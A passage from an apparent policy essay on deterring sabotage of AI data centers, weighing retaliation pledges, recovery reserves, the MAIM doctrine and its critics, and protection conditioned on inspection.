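As of late 2026, no government appears to have publicly promised to retaliate specifically for attacks on AI infrastructure. The evidence is indirect, and a little-noticed pledge could exist. Harding urged Washington to adopt such a policy in the spring of 2026, so it probably had none at the time. In June, the American Security Project wrote that no legal framework defined what the US owed to privately owned AI sites abroad. Natalie Balents, a technology policy specialist writing for the site defense.info, thought the US had "barely started" to discuss what it would do about strikes on data centers at home.

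The nearest official statement concerned cyberattacks in general. In March 2026, Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that attacks on American digital infrastructure, sophisticated or not, would have repercussions, as Combs (2026) reported in *US to take on states that carry out cyber attacks*. Some months earlier, an assistant director of the FBI had said that a successful cyberattack on critical technology systems would probably count as an act of war, but the FBI does not make that decision. China's nearest equivalent was the Global Times editorial, which did not bind the government.

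The US had gone somewhat further in practice than in policy. According to Egypt Independent, it attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's bombardment of its neighbors' data centers. A saboteur might conclude that the US considers such buildings fair targets in a war. It would learn little about a peacetime attack, or about American aims, since the US never announced a rule that the strike enforced. Congress has required the Pentagon to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

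### Recovery without punishment

A government that doubts its own threats can spend the money on denial and recovery instead. It can harden sites against missiles and hackers, disperse them, keep copies of models and data elsewhere, and hold computing capacity in reserve. Mueller points out that these measures do not depend on anyone's will, because they are already in place when the saboteur decides whether to attack. But the owner pays for them whether or not an attack comes, and a partial defense may be worth little if the saboteur can attack whichever weak point remains.

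Costs vary greatly between measures. Copying models and data is cheap, and backups in another region would have prevented most of the permanent data losses in the 2026 strikes. Replacing the chips is much harder. The American Security Project notes that a fully fault-tolerant site needs a duplicate of everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and says that 1% of data center capacity is available. It estimates that the US needs at least $500 billion in computing beyond current plans to close the gaps it identifies by 2030, compared with $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. Those figures cover AI services for government and industry as well as frontier training.

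Companies are also concentrating their computing power, because large sites are more efficient. *Data Center Warfare* lists an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, both under development. Spreading the same chips over 20 sites would force a saboteur to hit more targets, but it would also slow training and require more power connections, guards and staff. Private owners have little reason to accept these drawbacks for the sake of national deterrence unless the government pays or compels them.

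A weak threat can be enough to deter sabotage if the victim can recover. Suppose the saboteur's gain of 100 comes from a 12-month delay, but reserves let the victim resume after three months. If the gain shrinks in proportion, it falls to 25, and a 60% chance of success makes the expected gain 15. The cyber reply, with an expected punishment of about 19, could not deter the original attack but is just enough to deter this one.

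Unlike a second strike, however, recovery punishes no one. A surviving copy of a model lets the victim resume work, but the saboteur has lost only what it spent on the operation. If nobody will punish it, an expected gain of 15 still justifies spending 2 on a covert attack, and it can try again the next month. Mueller similarly argues that denial in general gives little protection against attacks that take almost no resources to attempt. Fast recovery can also make severe threats harder to believe, because the victim has less reason to risk a war over three lost months.

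### Whether AI programs should be protected

All these measures make sense only if preventing sabotage is desirable. Supporters of threatening retaliation argue that a state has a right to develop technology on its own territory, and that fearing the result does not entitle a rival to destroy private property or kill engineers. They also expect a convincing threat to prevent attacks that might otherwise escalate into war.

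Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so that rivals can sabotage any bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway and refuses transparency, they think others would have ample proof of its belligerent intentions. They do not discuss a pledge to punish saboteurs, but an effective pledge would, like hardening, protect a state's bid for dominance from sabotage.

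Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND criticized MAIM soon after its publication, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Because nobody can be sure when a rival's program becomes dangerous, they expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and perhaps attack by mistake. They also doubted that the threat would work, since a state would lose its program whether it gave in or was sabotaged. Mazarr has since added that a state that finished its superintelligence before an attack could use it to prevent the attack.

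Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics mistake self-defense for aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to preserve a balance. They agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause premature attacks, but say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. Their proposals for agreed escalation ladders, inspections and talks about red lines would make the attacks more predictable.

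The first reply depends on who decides that a program is a bid for dominance. Under MAIM the saboteur decides, using intelligence that both sides of this debate consider unreliable, and the program's owner will usually see it as a commercial or defensive project. The second reply is stronger, because states feared each other's AI before anyone proposed MAIM, and a government that rejected the doctrine might still order an attack. But a government that had publicly promised sabotage would be under pressure to carry out its threat in a doubtful case, for the same reasons that a pledge makes retaliation more likely.

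Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large and how sudden an advantage AI could give a state. If a state could go from automated research to overwhelming superiority within months, its rivals would need a way to stop it in time, and protecting its data centers could be disastrous for those rivals. Mazarr instead expects a long series of uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could dominate the other. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Mazarr and Fearon are right, keeping AI programs vulnerable to sabotage prevents little and invites attacks.

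Mazarr therefore wants the US and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He opposes threatening to sabotage a rival's program, but he would keep the ability to retaliate and so supports threatening anyone who commits sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI ecosystem and new ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They present these measures as a way to avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, whichever country leads.

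### One pledge, two recommendations

Delaney's advice depends on which outcome the reader prefers. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, he suggests building data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgoing the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch the program and disrupt it without missiles. For those who prefer the race, he suggests hardened sites, distributed training, assurances to China and a credible commitment to severe retaliation. He adds that committing to retaliation also suits anyone who strongly objects to China controlling a large part of the future.

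Two people can agree about a pledge's effects and still disagree about whether to make it. Suppose that without the pledge there is a 50% chance of a joint slowdown, a 40% chance that the US races ahead undisturbed and a 10% chance of war. The pledge changes these to 20%, 70% and 10%. Both people value war at 0. The first thinks unaligned AI is the main danger and values the slowdown at 80 and the race at 40. The second fears Chinese power more and values the slowdown at 50 and the race at 70.

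| | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Values the slowdown more | 56 | 44 |
| Values the American race more | 53 | 59 |

The first person should oppose the pledge and the second should support it. They already agree about China's likely response, so better intelligence about it would not settle their dispute. The second person might change sides if the pledge also made war more likely. With these values, the benefit would be cancelled if the chance of war rose from 10% to about 19% and the chance of the race fell by the same amount.

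### Protection in return for inspection

A government could try to satisfy both people by protecting only programs open to inspection. States would promise not to sabotage a program whose owner let inspectors check its chips and research methods, and to respond together if anyone sabotaged it. An owner that expelled the inspectors, or let AI systems design their successors without human oversight, would lose the protection. A rival would have less reason to fear an inspected program, so it would gain less from sabotage. It would also expect a harsher and more united response, since it could hardly claim self-defense against a project that its own experts had visited.

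Verification tools are at an early stage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods of verifying where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that enforcing agreements on AI would take severe sanctions at a minimum, and that even small violations may need a response. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, are pessimistic about inspection. They argue that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets, and a rival could use what they learned to steal the technology or plan an attack.

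Nuclear history gives the idea mixed support. India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, although neither inspects the other's sites. But Iraq's Osirak reactor was under international inspection when Israel bombed it in 1981. Israel did not trust the inspectors to detect a weapons program in time, and a state that feared superintelligence might likewise distrust inspectors who could count chips but not judge a new algorithm.

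The condition itself may also be hard to believe. If a missile destroyed an American training site that had refused inspection, the US would probably retaliate anyway, and a saboteur would expect it to. A government could more plausibly withhold protection from other countries' sites, or decline to respond to covert sabotage of its own. The rule would then put the most pressure on states that depend on an ally's protection, and the least on the US and China, which worry most about each other's programs.
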